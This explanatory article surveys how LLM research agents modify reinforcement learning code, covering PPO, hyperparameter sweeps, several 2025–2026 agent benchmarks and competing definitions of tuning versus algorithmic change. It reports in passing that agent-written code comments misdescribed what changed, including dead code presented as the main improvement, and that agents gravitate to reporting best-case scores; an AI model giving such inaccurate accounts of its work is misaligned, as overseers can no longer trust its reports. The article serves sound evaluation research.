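# Hyperparameter sweeps and algorithmic reasoning in LLM agents on reinforcement learning tasks

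## Background: reinforcement learning runs, hyperparameters and research agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to earn higher ones. Getting this to work takes a good deal of engineering, and researchers have begun to hand part of it to research agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that read and edit code, launch training runs and read the results in a loop.

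Suppose an LLM agent is given a working RL program and told to raise its score. It can tune the program by trying other values for settings such as the learning rate and keeping whichever scores best. It can also change the algorithm by rewriting the procedure by which the program learns. Both approaches can raise the score by the same amount, but a well-chosen learning rate may suit only one environment, while a better learning procedure may carry over to many. Anyone judging the run therefore needs to find out what the agent did, whether the new algorithm caused the gain, and whether the habit of tuning comes from the agent or from the task.

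### What happens in a training run

At each timestep $t$, the program observes the state of the environment, $s_t$, and picks an action, $a_t$. The environment then produces a reward, $r_t$, and a new state. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the rule for picking actions. It is usually a neural network with weights $\theta$ that assigns a probability to every available action. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and training aims to maximize the expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

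The policy produces its own training data, so a run has to alternate between collecting experience and learning from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does this in a simple way. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method, and it matters here because Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *MLGym*, a benchmark for research agents, use a PPO implementation as the starting code for all three of their RL tasks. (Starting code is the working implementation that the agent has to improve.)

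In each round of PPO, the current policy plays for a fixed number of timesteps to collect a batch of data. The program then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. It makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Then it collects a new batch with the updated policy. On their simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 timesteps, minibatches of 64 and ten passes. With a single copy of the environment, this gives 320 weight updates per round and about 490 rounds in a run of a million timesteps.

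The advantage estimate relies on a second learned function, $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$ onwards. The one-step surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the estimate adds up the surprises from step $t$ to the end of the batch segment, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

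The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate uses rewards the policy received before relying on the predictions of $V$.

Several passes over the same batch can push the policy much too far, and PPO's main contribution is an objective that removes the incentive to go there:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

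- $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the timesteps in the batch.
- $\rho_t(\theta)$ is a ratio: the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ under $\theta$, the weights now in training, divided by the probability of the same action under the older weights that gathered the data. (The original paper writes $r_t(\theta)$; the letter $\rho$ avoids a clash with the reward.)
- $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage estimate.
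- $\epsilon$ is the clip range, for instance 0.2.
- $\mathrm{clip}$ leaves the ratio alone inside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end.

If an action has advantage 2 and its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further would not change this minimum, so the timestep contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −2 instead, the unclipped term is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the update still lowers the action's probability.

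In practice PPO often maximises $L^{CLIP} - c_1 L^{VF} + c_2 S$, where $L^{VF}$ is the squared error of $V$ and $S$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The entropy term encourages exploration. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the last two terms, and Schulman and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.01 in their Atari experiments.

Many parts of a run are random, including the initial weights, the sampled actions and some events in the environment. A seed is the number that fixes all this randomness. The same code with the same hyperparameters can give quite different scores on different seeds.

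### Two kinds of edit

Hyperparameters are values that the algorithm is given and does not learn. They include the learning rate (the size of each weight update), $\epsilon$, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, $c_2$, the batch size and the number of passes. Moving $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, training for longer and enlarging the network are all tuning changes, because they leave the learning procedure the same.

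An algorithmic change alters the procedure. The agent might replace the clipping, compute $\hat{A}_t$ from a different formula, or add a new learning signal. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that PPO's outer loop works with any objective, and human researchers have tried many. Zhu and Rosendo (2020), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm*, objected to the sudden flattening that clipping causes and replaced the flat ends with another function. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the clipping altogether. The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it changes a hyperparameter or the algorithm, since halving $\epsilon$ and deleting the clip can each take one line of code. Some edits arguably do both. For example, setting $\lambda$ to 1 turns the estimator above into a different published one.

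The original PPO experiments include both kinds of edit. Schulman and colleagues trained several versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Two of the versions use a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities have drifted from the old ones.

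| Objective | Settings tried | Average scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |

Each row of the table shows the effect of tuning, and comparing rows shows the effect of changing the algorithm. Performance collapses when the clip is removed without a substitute, although the average falls below zero only because of one task, the running robot HalfCheetah. Among the versions that work, tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Switching from the best clipped version to the best KL version lowers the score by 0.08, while keeping clipping and moving $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers it by 0.12. Someone who compared only clipping at 0.3 (0.70)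 with the adaptive penalty at 0.01 (0.74) would have concluded that the penalty is the better algorithm.

### Sweeps and the methods that automate them

A hyperparameter sweep is a series of runs that differ only in hyperparameter values. A typical sweep in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines nine step sizes (another name for learning rates), each about double the last, with nine values of an exploration temperature, and uses 30 seeds for every setting. That makes 81 settings and 2,430 runs for each method and environment. According to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which used about four and a half years of GPU time, sweeps and per-environment tuning take more compute than any other part of RL research. It also reports that leading RL algorithms tend to have more hyperparameters than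 the ones they replace, which increases the compute needed for tuning.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends hyperparameter sweeps as a way to understand how an algorithm behaves across settings, and warns against reporting only the best setting's score. A research agent that is trying to raise a score has an incentive to look only for the best setting and report that result.

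Changing an RL algorithm's hyperparameters usually affects its performance. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, swept up to eleven hyperparameters of three RL algorithms, including PPO, on a range of small environments and simulated robots. The worst value of a hyperparameter came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect in each environment, but which ones varied by environment. Even the clip range, which researchers seldom tune, could determine whether a simulated four-legged robot learned at all.

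People who do not want to pick values by hand can use one of several standard search methods:

- Grid search runs every combination of a few values chosen beforehand, so seven hyperparameters with three values each already mean 2,187 runs.
- Random search draws each setting at random from chosen ranges.
- TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) models where good and bad settings have fallen so far and proposes new ones that resemble the good.
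- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples settings from a bell-shaped cloud, then shifts and reshapes the cloud towards those that scored well.

Random search is cruder than the last two methods, but it can work well. Eimer and colleagues used it to tune only PPO's learning rate on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm. With ten training runs per search, it reached an average score of 78 (lower is better), compared with 81 for the best single seed in their much larger sweeps. But its results can vary widely between searches. On another task, Pendulum, they used it to tune three hyperparameters of the RL algorithm SAC and repeated the search five times. The average score was 401, with a standard deviation of 363. Some searches found a good setting and others never did, so a single lucky search would have overstated how well the method works.

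The same hyperparameters apply when RL is used to further train a language model. *LLMZero* (2026) lists the settings from a random search over them. One run used a learning rate of 0.0000265, a clip ratio of 0.17 and six sampled answers at a time, while another used a learning rate of 0.0000169, a clip ratio of 0.30 and twelve sampled answers at a time.

Random search, TPE and CMA-ES are classical optimisers, which choose hyperparameters without an LLM. Somebody has to list the hyperparameters for them and usually set the ranges too. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares classical optimisers with LLM agents on language-model training rather than RL. The researchers extracted 14 hyperparameters from a training script, set the ranges by hand, and let classical optimisers search that space. One of the LLM agents could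 instead rewrite the script itself. A classical optimiser can change the loss function only if a human has put a choice of loss functions on the list. With an ordinary list, it can only make tuning changes. An agent with access to the code is not limited to tuning, so its gains need interpreting.

### What a research agent does on an RL task

An LLM on its own only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. MLGym's scaffold is adapted from SWE-agent, a system built for software repair. At every step, the LLM writes a short discussion and one command, and the scaffold executes the command and returns the output. Each prompt includes the five most recent exchanges in full.

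On the benchmark's RL tasks (a maze, a car that has to climb a steep hill, and a small version of the arcade game Breakout), the agent typically starts by reading the PPO code, as its instructions advise. It then edits a configuration value or part of the program, starts a training run, and looks at the output. It can also call a validation command, which runs the official evaluation script and reports the current score. For RL tasks, the script takes a set of models trained on prescribed seeds and averages their reward over a further set of environment seeds. The agent can read the script but cannot change it. It can validate as often as it likes, and when it finishes or has used its 50 steps, its code becomes the final submission. The baseline is the score of the unmodified starting code.

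The agent's instructions are to "achieve the best possible score", and they don't require a new algorithm. Each command can run for at most 30 minutes. An average agent run on these tasks lasted two hours and the PPO baseline takes about 15 minutes to train, so an agent has time for only perhaps eight baseline-length training runs in sequence. Nathani and colleagues report that the agents usually beat their baselines by finding better hyperparameters.

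An agent run's trajectory is the full record of its messages, code edits, experiments and scores. It is the main evidence of what the agent did, and it contains more than the LLM had in its context at any one step. Summaries of a trajectory can hide what kind of changes the agent made. Nathani and colleagues found that, across RL and other tasks combined, editing commands made up half of the agents' actions and code searches about 1%. But an edit that doubles the learning rate and one that replaces the advantage estimator each count as one edit, and telling them apart requires reading the code diffs.

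Newer scaffolds keep a more useful record. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Agentic Scientist* that agents which only pursue a higher score can end up as flexible hyperparameter optimisers. Their system splits each research cycle between two agents. An ideation agent, which is not allowed to run experiments, writes down a falsifiable hypothesis and a plan. An execution agent then builds variants of the program, saves each one without overwriting the last, and scores them. A variant replaces the current best program only if it runs correctly and scores strictly higher. The log contains the stated idea, the code meant to implement it and the score, so a reader can check whether an "improved exploration method" was only a larger entropy coefficient.

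## What agents have done on reinforcement learning tasks

The claim that research agents improve RL programs mainly by tuning them dates to the MLGym benchmark of February 2025. Nathani and colleagues also reported that the models of the time came up with no new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. Two projects from 2026 aimed for more than a better score. One instructed agents to invent a method, and the other used a search designed to rewrite the algorithm.

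### Improving a working PPO program

Three of MLGym's 13 tasks are RL tasks: Breakout, Mountain Car and MetaMaze, a maze in which the program observes only its immediate surroundings. Nathani and colleagues ran five models four times on each task. Every run started from the same PPO code and had 50 steps. The table gives each model's best validation score across its four runs.

| Task | Starting code | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1-preview |
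|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 48.8 | 58.9 | no valid result | 35.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| Mountain Car | 33.8 | 18.7 | −215.8 | 36.3 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| MetaMaze | 15.7 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 48.6 | 27.9 | 35.0 |

Ten of the 15 model-task combinations beat the starting code. Claude tripled the maze score, and o1-preview nearly tripled the Mountain Car score. But each agent's score is its best validation result from four runs, while the baseline is a single number with no reported spread across seeds. An agent that validated often also had many chances to get a lucky result. Agents could also lose a good program after finding it. Claude's best Breakout submission scored 17.7, half the score of its best attempt. All five models date from 2024 and have since been succeeded, so these scores don't represent current models.

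Nathani and colleagues found that agents took more actions on RL tasks than on any others, and spent many of them reading files because the RL code was the most complex in the benchmark. RL and language modelling tasks also had the highest failure rates. The trajectories offer limited support for the tuning claim, because the researchers' count of edits doesn't separate tuning from algorithmic changes. Their claim about better hyperparameters summarizes the whole benchmark, which also includes image classification and house price prediction, and they give no separate figure for RL. The summary deserves some weight because they had access to the trajectories, but it isn't a measured rate.

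The agents also had little to build a new algorithm from, because the experiments did not use MLGym's literature search tool or its memory for past results. Without the memory, an agent can lose sight of its older experiments in a long run and then make only local changes to recent configurations, according to Nathani and colleagues, and such changes look a lot like hyperparameter tuning.

### Inventing a method to beat a strong baseline

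For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers with oral, spotlight or highlight status at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's own method from its code. They left the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the paper had used as baselines. The agent had to propose a new method that beat those baselines. It could search the literature and the web, but the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the source papers and filtered out web results from after October 2024.

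One of the five tasks is an RL task from *Prioritized Generative Replay*, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. PPO discards its data after each round, but many other RL algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and keep training on samples from it. The withheld method adds artificial experience to the buffer. It trains a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to produce this experience, and steers the model towards experience the policy can learn the most from.

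The main agent was GPT-5 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. It had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model usage per run. The researchers also tested two commercial scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with twice the time and money. The table's returns for Codex and Claude Code were converted from the normalised scores in the paper.

| Method or agent | Average return | Share of the withheld method's return |
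|---|---|---|
| Withheld method | 4,102 | 100% |
| Strongest baseline | 3,395 | 83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | about 2,040 | 50% |
| GPT-5 agent, best of three runs | 1,407 | 34% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | about 890 | 22% |
| GPT-5 agent, mean of three runs | 580 | 14% |
| GPT-5 agent with the idea as a hint | 71 | 2% |
| GPT-5 agent with parallel jobs | 0 | 0% |

No agent came near the baseline, although the baseline's code was in the repository. An agent that trained the supplied method properly, or tuned it a little, should have scored far higher than any of these. The GPT-5 agent spent an average of $1.62 on the main part of the task, so money was not the constraint. It made its first graded attempt after about 14 minutes and made about four per run. The results varied widely between runs, with a mean of 580 and a standard deviation of 585.

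The agents did propose algorithmic changes. Garikaparthi and colleagues extracted the core idea from each run and found that four of the five methods on the replay-buffer task prioritized "transitions at critical decision boundaries" and added some mechanism for diversity. These were attempts at a new algorithm, because they changed which stored experience the algorithm learns from, but they were close variations on a single idea. The agents' methods were also similar to one another on each of the other four tasks, which are not RL. On a continual learning task, for example, more than 20 runs all combined the same two known techniques under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues think that agents settle on one approach early, often influenced by the baseline code they have just read, and then make local changes to it.

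To test whether poor ideas explained the low scores, the researchers also gave the agent a short description of the withheld method's central idea, without code or hyperparameters. The agent's written plan described the method faithfully, but its implementation didn't work. The diffusion model never produced any experience, and the buffer for generated data was empty at every checkpoint. The run also hit errors with image observations and missing parts of a simulator interface. At one point the agent checked on a stalled training job for more than ten minutes, over 55 messages, while the log showed the same start-up line. The final average return was 71, with 182 on one seed and 14 on another.

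Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude from their hint experiments that agents have more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them. For the RL task, the evidence is a single hinted run, though the empty buffer makes the cause of its failure unusually clear. Other tasks supported the conclusion less clearly. On a language task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, the hinted agent reached 83% of the withheld method's score, while the best run without a hint reached 49%.

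The run with parallel jobs tested whether agents do better when they can train several programs at once, which in principle allows a broader hyperparameter search in the same time. The agent launched three jobs on simulated robots and checked their logs. Because the logs were empty, it assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The agent's return was zero on all 11 seeds.

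More time didn't help most runs either. When the researchers resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, most stayed on a plateau and spent the extra time on retries. This result covers all five tasks, and the researchers give no separate figure for RL.

Agents therefore do more than tune hyperparameters on hard RL problems. In the replay-buffer task, where the goal was a new method, they tried to develop one. The agent that received a hint planned what looked like a sound algorithmic change, but its training used no generated data. Anyone judging such a run should check whether the new component ever ran.

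### Searching over the algorithm itself

In *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the LLM only writes variants of the RL code. A fixed program chooses which part to vary, trains the variants and keeps the best ones, so the LLM, unlike a research agent, doesn't decide what to run next.

The system splits an RL algorithm into five functions, which

- turn the raw observation into input for the networks,
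- compute the target that the value estimate should move towards,
- measure the error of the value estimate (the critic loss),
- define the objective for the policy, and
- adjust the reward to encourage exploration.

The LLM can rewrite these functions but can't change the learning rate, batch size or network size, which are set outside them. This rules out an ordinary hyperparameter sweep, though the LLM can still tune constants inside the functions.

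Li and colleagues applied the system to 26 combinations of task and algorithm: 17 with SAC (soft actor-critic), five with PPO and four with DQN. The tasks range from balancing a pole to simulated walking, driving and manipulation by a robot arm. DQN learns a value for every available action and picks the one with the highest value. SAC learns from a replay buffer, trains two value networks, called critics, and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

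At first the LLM changes one function at a time, in batches of ten variants. The program chooses the function $k$ for the next batch with a bandit rule, a standard way of dividing trials between options that have worked and options that have had few tries:

$$k_t = \arg\max_k\left[\bar{r}_k + c_t\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_k}}\right], \qquad c_t = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1+t/5}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of batches so far, $n_k$ is the number spent on function $k$, and $\bar{r}_k$ is the average relative improvement from those batches. Suppose that after ten batches the critic loss has had four, with an average gain of 10%, and the exploration function has had one, with a gain of 2%. The critic loss scores 0.10 + 0.62 = 0.72 and the exploration function scores 0.02 + 1.24 = 1.26, so the next batch goes to the exploration function. The program drops a function after several batches in a row with gains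 below 2%. It then merges the best versions of the five functions, after which the LLM can rewrite any of them together. After each round, short notes on what distinguished the winners go into the next prompt.

Training every variant in full would take about 1,330 GPU-hours per search on the simulated walking and running tasks with SAC. The system cuts this to about 87 by training most variants only briefly.

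| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Programs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| Second test | 200,000 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Final | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

The program with the best final score wins. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the short first stage eliminates algorithms that learn slowly at first but do well later.

### What the search changed

The most common discovery was a different critic loss. A critic learns by reducing the gap $e$ between its prediction and a target, and the target depends partly on the critics' own earlier guesses, so it can be badly wrong. The standard loss squares the gap, which lets a few wild targets dominate an update. The Huber loss squares small gaps and grows only linearly beyond a threshold $\delta$:

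$$L_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, a gap of 10 gives a loss of 9.5 instead of 50, and the gradient with respect to the critic's prediction is a tenth as large. The winning programs used this loss or a similar one on 16 of the 17 SAC tasks, all five PPO tasks and three of the four DQN tasks. Li and colleagues note that it is an old idea, which DQN's creators used in 2015.

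A second discovery concerns how SAC combines the estimates of its two critics. The standard algorithm uses the lower of the two, to guard against overestimation. On 12 of the 17 tasks, the winning program mixed the lower estimate with the average or a similar combination, and changed the mixture during training. Li and colleagues say that nobody had proposed such a schedule for SAC. At least three of the winning programs phase out the change completely, so by the end of training they use only the lower estimate, as standard SAC does.

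The changes in the PPO winners were closer to hyperparameter tuning. Four of the five replaced the constant $\lambda$ in the advantage estimate with a schedule, and the fifth used two values side by side. Four narrowed the clip range $\epsilon$ during training, in one case from 0.2 to 0.1. All five added a penalty on the KL divergence to the clipped objective. Schulman and colleagues had compared clipping and the penalty as alternatives in the original PPO experiments. Other edits were effectively tuning. One DQN winner halved the critic loss, which Li and colleagues counted as no change because a different learning rate would have the same effect. Two SAC winners multiplied the reward by five or ten.

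Much of the evolved code for the manipulation and driving tasks was task-specific. Every winning program for these tasks converted the raw observation into features such as distances and contacts, and all five manipulation winners gave the policy extra reward for progress towards the goal. Such edits can make a failing run succeed, but they encode knowledge about one task and would help little on another.

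The LLM's code comments did not reliably describe what had changed. In three of the four DQN winners, the comments described a new way of combining two critics as the main change, but DQN as set up here has only one critic, so that code never ran. One PPO winner had the sign of its entropy term reversed, so the term penalised varied actions instead of encouraging them as it normally does, yet the program still beat its baseline by 84%. Li and colleagues found these cases by reading the code that executes.

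### How much the changes gained

The evolved program had a higher average return than its starting code in all 26 combinations. The median gain was 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. The starting code was the researchers' own implementation, which they had not tuned. For PPO and DQN, they reused the budgets and hyperparameters from SAC unchanged, and they say both would do better with their own settings. The paper also has no comparison with the old algorithm tuned using as many runs and as much compute as the search. A plain hyperparameter sweep may therefore have found a good deal of the gains.

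Li and colleagues checked whether a weak implementation explained the gains. For nine walking and running tasks, they restarted the search from public SAC implementations with the same network size and hyperparameters, and the median gain fell to 2.6%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution had raised the return of the researchers' own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054. The SAC from CleanRL, a public library of RL code, scored 11,002 before any evolution, which was already higher than the researchers' evolved version, and 11,065 after it.

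Six of the nine gains over public code were also smaller than the combined spread between seeds. The three that exceeded it were gains of 0.5% and 2.6% on two tasks with a two-legged walker, and a 27% rise in return on the four-legged Ant. The Ant result is the best evidence that the search can usefully improve a respectable implementation, though the gain was only 1.34 times the spread.

The largest gains are the least reliable. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the average return rose 363-fold, from 5 to 1,825, but the returns on the three seeds were 240, 4,459 and 776. On a pick-and-place task, the evolved program scored 2,887 on one seed and below 4 on the other two. Li and colleagues describe these as solutions that sometimes train.

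The evolved programs very probably do learn better than the code they started from. In 11 of the 26 combinations, the worst seed of the evolved program beat the best seed of the starting code. For PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, scores ranged from 1,510 to 2,128 before evolution and from 3,444 to 3,575 after it. If evolution made no difference, three seeds would all beat three others about one time in 20, or in one or two of the 26 combinations. The comparison somewhat favors the evolved programs, because the final selection used the same three seed numbers. It also leaves open how much better they are than a tuned version of the starting code.

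Some of the changes also helped on other tasks. Li and colleagues trained each of four winning SAC programs on eight walking and running tasks for which the search had not developed it. Two programs improved the return on seven of the eight tasks, another on six, and the fourth on only two. The fourth program's schedules switched at fixed step counts. Other programs set their schedules by the fraction of training completed or adjusted their thresholds to the errors that occurred, which probably helped them to transfer. A learning rate that suited only one task would probably not transfer like this. But the comparison was again with the researchers' own SAC, so part of the benefit may come from fixing weaknesses that better implementations don't have.

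Outside researchers can't yet check much of this, because Li and colleagues withhold the name of the LLM while the paper is anonymous and promise to release the code only once a venue accepts the paper.

### How few tasks this covers

Research agents that chose their own experiments worked on four RL tasks in these studies. Three were small PPO exercises, which 2024 models attempted in 60 runs. The fourth was the replay-buffer problem, which newer models attempted in a handful of runs. Li and colleagues add 21 environments (their PPO tasks reuse five of the SAC ones), but their system directs the LLM towards algorithmic edits, so their results can't show how often an agent would make such edits on its own. None of the three studies measures what share of the agents' edits on RL tasks were tuning changes.

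## Where tuning ends and an algorithmic change begins

Measuring that share requires a definition that different people would apply to the same diff in the same way. Research groups published at least three definitions in 2026. All three count a new learning rate as tuning, but they classify many ordinary RL edits differently. Under one of them, even a switch from PPO to SAC is not a change of strategy.

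### What the edit touches

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research repositories and asked them to improve the training algorithm in each. Two of the tasks use RL. In one, a language model learns to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in the other, an image generator learns to produce pictures that score well on an aesthetic scale. The other eight tasks include supervised fine-tuning and weight pruning.

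They classify an edit by the part of the training procedure it touches, whatever its size. A hyperparameter is "a number the training algorithm takes as given", and an algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm. To apply this, they sort changes into eight families:

| How the run goes | How the model learns |
|---|---|
| how long it trains and how often it saves | the loss (adding, removing or reweighting a term) |
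| training hyperparameters | the supervision (a signal the procedure lacked before) |
| which checkpoint to keep | the update rule |
| how much trainable capacity to add, and where | the training data |

A submission can belong to several families at once. Of the 263 that Chi and colleagues could classify, 122 reached the right-hand column.

The definition and the list are not fully consistent. PPO's entropy coefficient $c_2$ is a number the algorithm takes as given, so by the definition, raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 is tuning. But the change also reweights a term of the loss, which the list puts in the right-hand column. PPO has two such weights, so a reviewer of an RL run will run into this problem early.

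### Strategy and execution

In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that post-train language models (train existing models further). They describe each training experiment by its strategy and its execution configuration. The strategy consists of the training algorithm, the source of the data (curated, self-generated or mixed) and the sequence of training stages. Everything else is execution, including hyperparameters, data formatting and bug fixes. They identify the algorithm by the trainer and loss that actually ran.

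They use the distinction to divide up what an agent failed to achieve. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best score that any configuration can reach with strategy $s$, let $V^*$ be the best score with any strategy, and let $V(\tau)$ be the best score in the agent's trajectory $\tau$. If the agent never leaves its first strategy, $s_1$, then

$$V^* - V(\tau) = \underbrace{V^* - V^*(s_1)}_{\text{strategy gap}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)}_{\text{execution gap}}.$$

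In the original PPO experiments, the adaptive KL penalty scored 0.71 with a target of 0.03 and 0.74 with its best target, while the best clipped version scored 0.82. Suppose an agent used the adaptive penalty with a target of 0.03, and the versions that Schulman and colleagues tested were the only options. The agent would fall 0.11 short of the best score, with 0.03 of the gap due to its setting and 0.08 due to its objective.

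That calculation treats each objective as a separate strategy. Lim and colleagues use only five algorithm labels, and PPO shares the label "reinforcement learning" with GRPO, a related algorithm common in language-model training. Under these labels, all the versions that Schulman and colleagues tested count as one strategy, so the whole 0.11 becomes an execution gap. How much of a shortfall looks like bad tuning therefore depends partly on how finely the labels divide the algorithms.

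The coarse labels made sense for finding out whether agents ever switch to a different kind of training (they seldom did). But they are not always coarser than Chi and colleagues' families. Lim and colleagues treat training all of a model's weights and training a small adapter as two different algorithms, while in *AI4AI-Bench* switching between them would only be a change in trainable capacity.

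### Coordinates in a design space

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how far a method lies from those that humans have published. They worked on six tasks in image classification, text classification, graph learning and time-series forecasting, none of them RL. For every task they collected between 24 and 81 human methods, 327 in total, and built a map of the design choices in four steps:

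1. LLM agents write a structured description of each human method, relying mainly on its code.
2. The agents group operations that do the same job into modules, list the alternatives that humans have used in each module, and work out which modules feed into which.
3. Human experts review the result and send back corrections, and the agents revise the map until the experts accept it.
4. The agents place every human method and every agent-designed method on the map. Experts inspect a sample of the agent-designed ones against the code that ran, and apply any systematic correction to all the affected methods.

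A method's coordinate is its list of choices, one per module. If $x_v(m)$ is the choice that method $m$ makes in module $v$, the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

$$d(m_1, m_2) = \sum_{v} \mathbb{I}\left[x_v(m_1) \neq x_v(m_2)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the choices differ and 0 when they match. Yang and colleagues then measure the distance from an agent's method to the nearest human one. The coordinate leaves out hyperparameters and small code differences. If an agent's choice fits an existing module but appears in no human method, the researchers add it as a new value. A method that the modules cannot express is "out of space".

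Nobody has published such a map for RL, but *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) is a possible start. Its task generator divides on-policy RL, which includes PPO, into six modules: the loss, the networks, the optimiser, the training loop, the targets and the activation functions. Suppose an agent starts from PPO, replaces the clip with a KL penalty, picks another activation function and doubles the learning rate. Its program is at distance 2 from the starting code, because the loss and the activation function count as changed modules and the learning rate doesn't count. If a published method had the same combination of modules, the program would be at distance 0 from the human methods.

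To judge whether an agent changed the algorithm, a reviewer needs to know how far its solution is from the starting code. Yang and colleagues report only how far it is from human work.

Six agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, attempted every task, with and without a prepared collection of the human papers and code. Each agent had 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten methods. Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had the same coordinate as a human method, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in one module. Only 3.2% fell outside the space. Among the methods within it, 95.3% of the individual choices had a human precedent.

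The ten or so methods from each configuration occupied a median of only 3.5 different coordinates. Many successive submissions must therefore have differed only in hyperparameters or other details that the map omits. This is consistent with the view of agents as tuners, although the study didn't measure tuning directly.

MLEvolve, a scaffold built for discovering machine learning algorithms, behaved quite differently from the other agents. It produced methods that differed from every human one in three or more modules 57.2% of the time. It ran on the same LLM as Codex, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Departing further from human methods didn't bring better scores. Among 13 entries (12 agent configurations and the best human result), MLEvolve's average rank was 10 without the human papers and 12 with them.

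These distances are only as reliable as the map. Every module has equal weight, so a new loss counts the same as a new activation function, and splitting one module into two can turn a distance of 1 into 2. A distance of 0 doesn't show that the agent copied anything. The experts checked only some of the placements, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with the LLMs.

### Eight edits under three definitions

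The table applies the definitions to eight edits that an agent might make to an RL program. The verdicts are extrapolations, since neither Lim and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues studied edits of this sort. The last column gives each edit's distance from the starting code, assuming a map with separate modules for the reward, the advantage estimate and the sampling of stored experience. Prioritised replay draws some stored experiences more often than others, usually those that the value estimate predicted badly. A shaped reward adds reward for partial progress.

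| Edit | Chi: what it touches | Lim: strategy or execution | Yang: modules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learning rate | the run | execution | 0 |
| Wider network | the run | execution | 0 |
| Entropy coefficient that decays | unclear | execution | 0 or 1 |
| Loss term whose weight was zero | learning | execution | 1 |
| Prioritised replay switched on by a library flag | learning | execution | 1 |
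| Shaped reward | learning | execution | 1 |
| New advantage estimator | learning | execution | 1 |
| PPO replaced by SAC | learning | execution | several |

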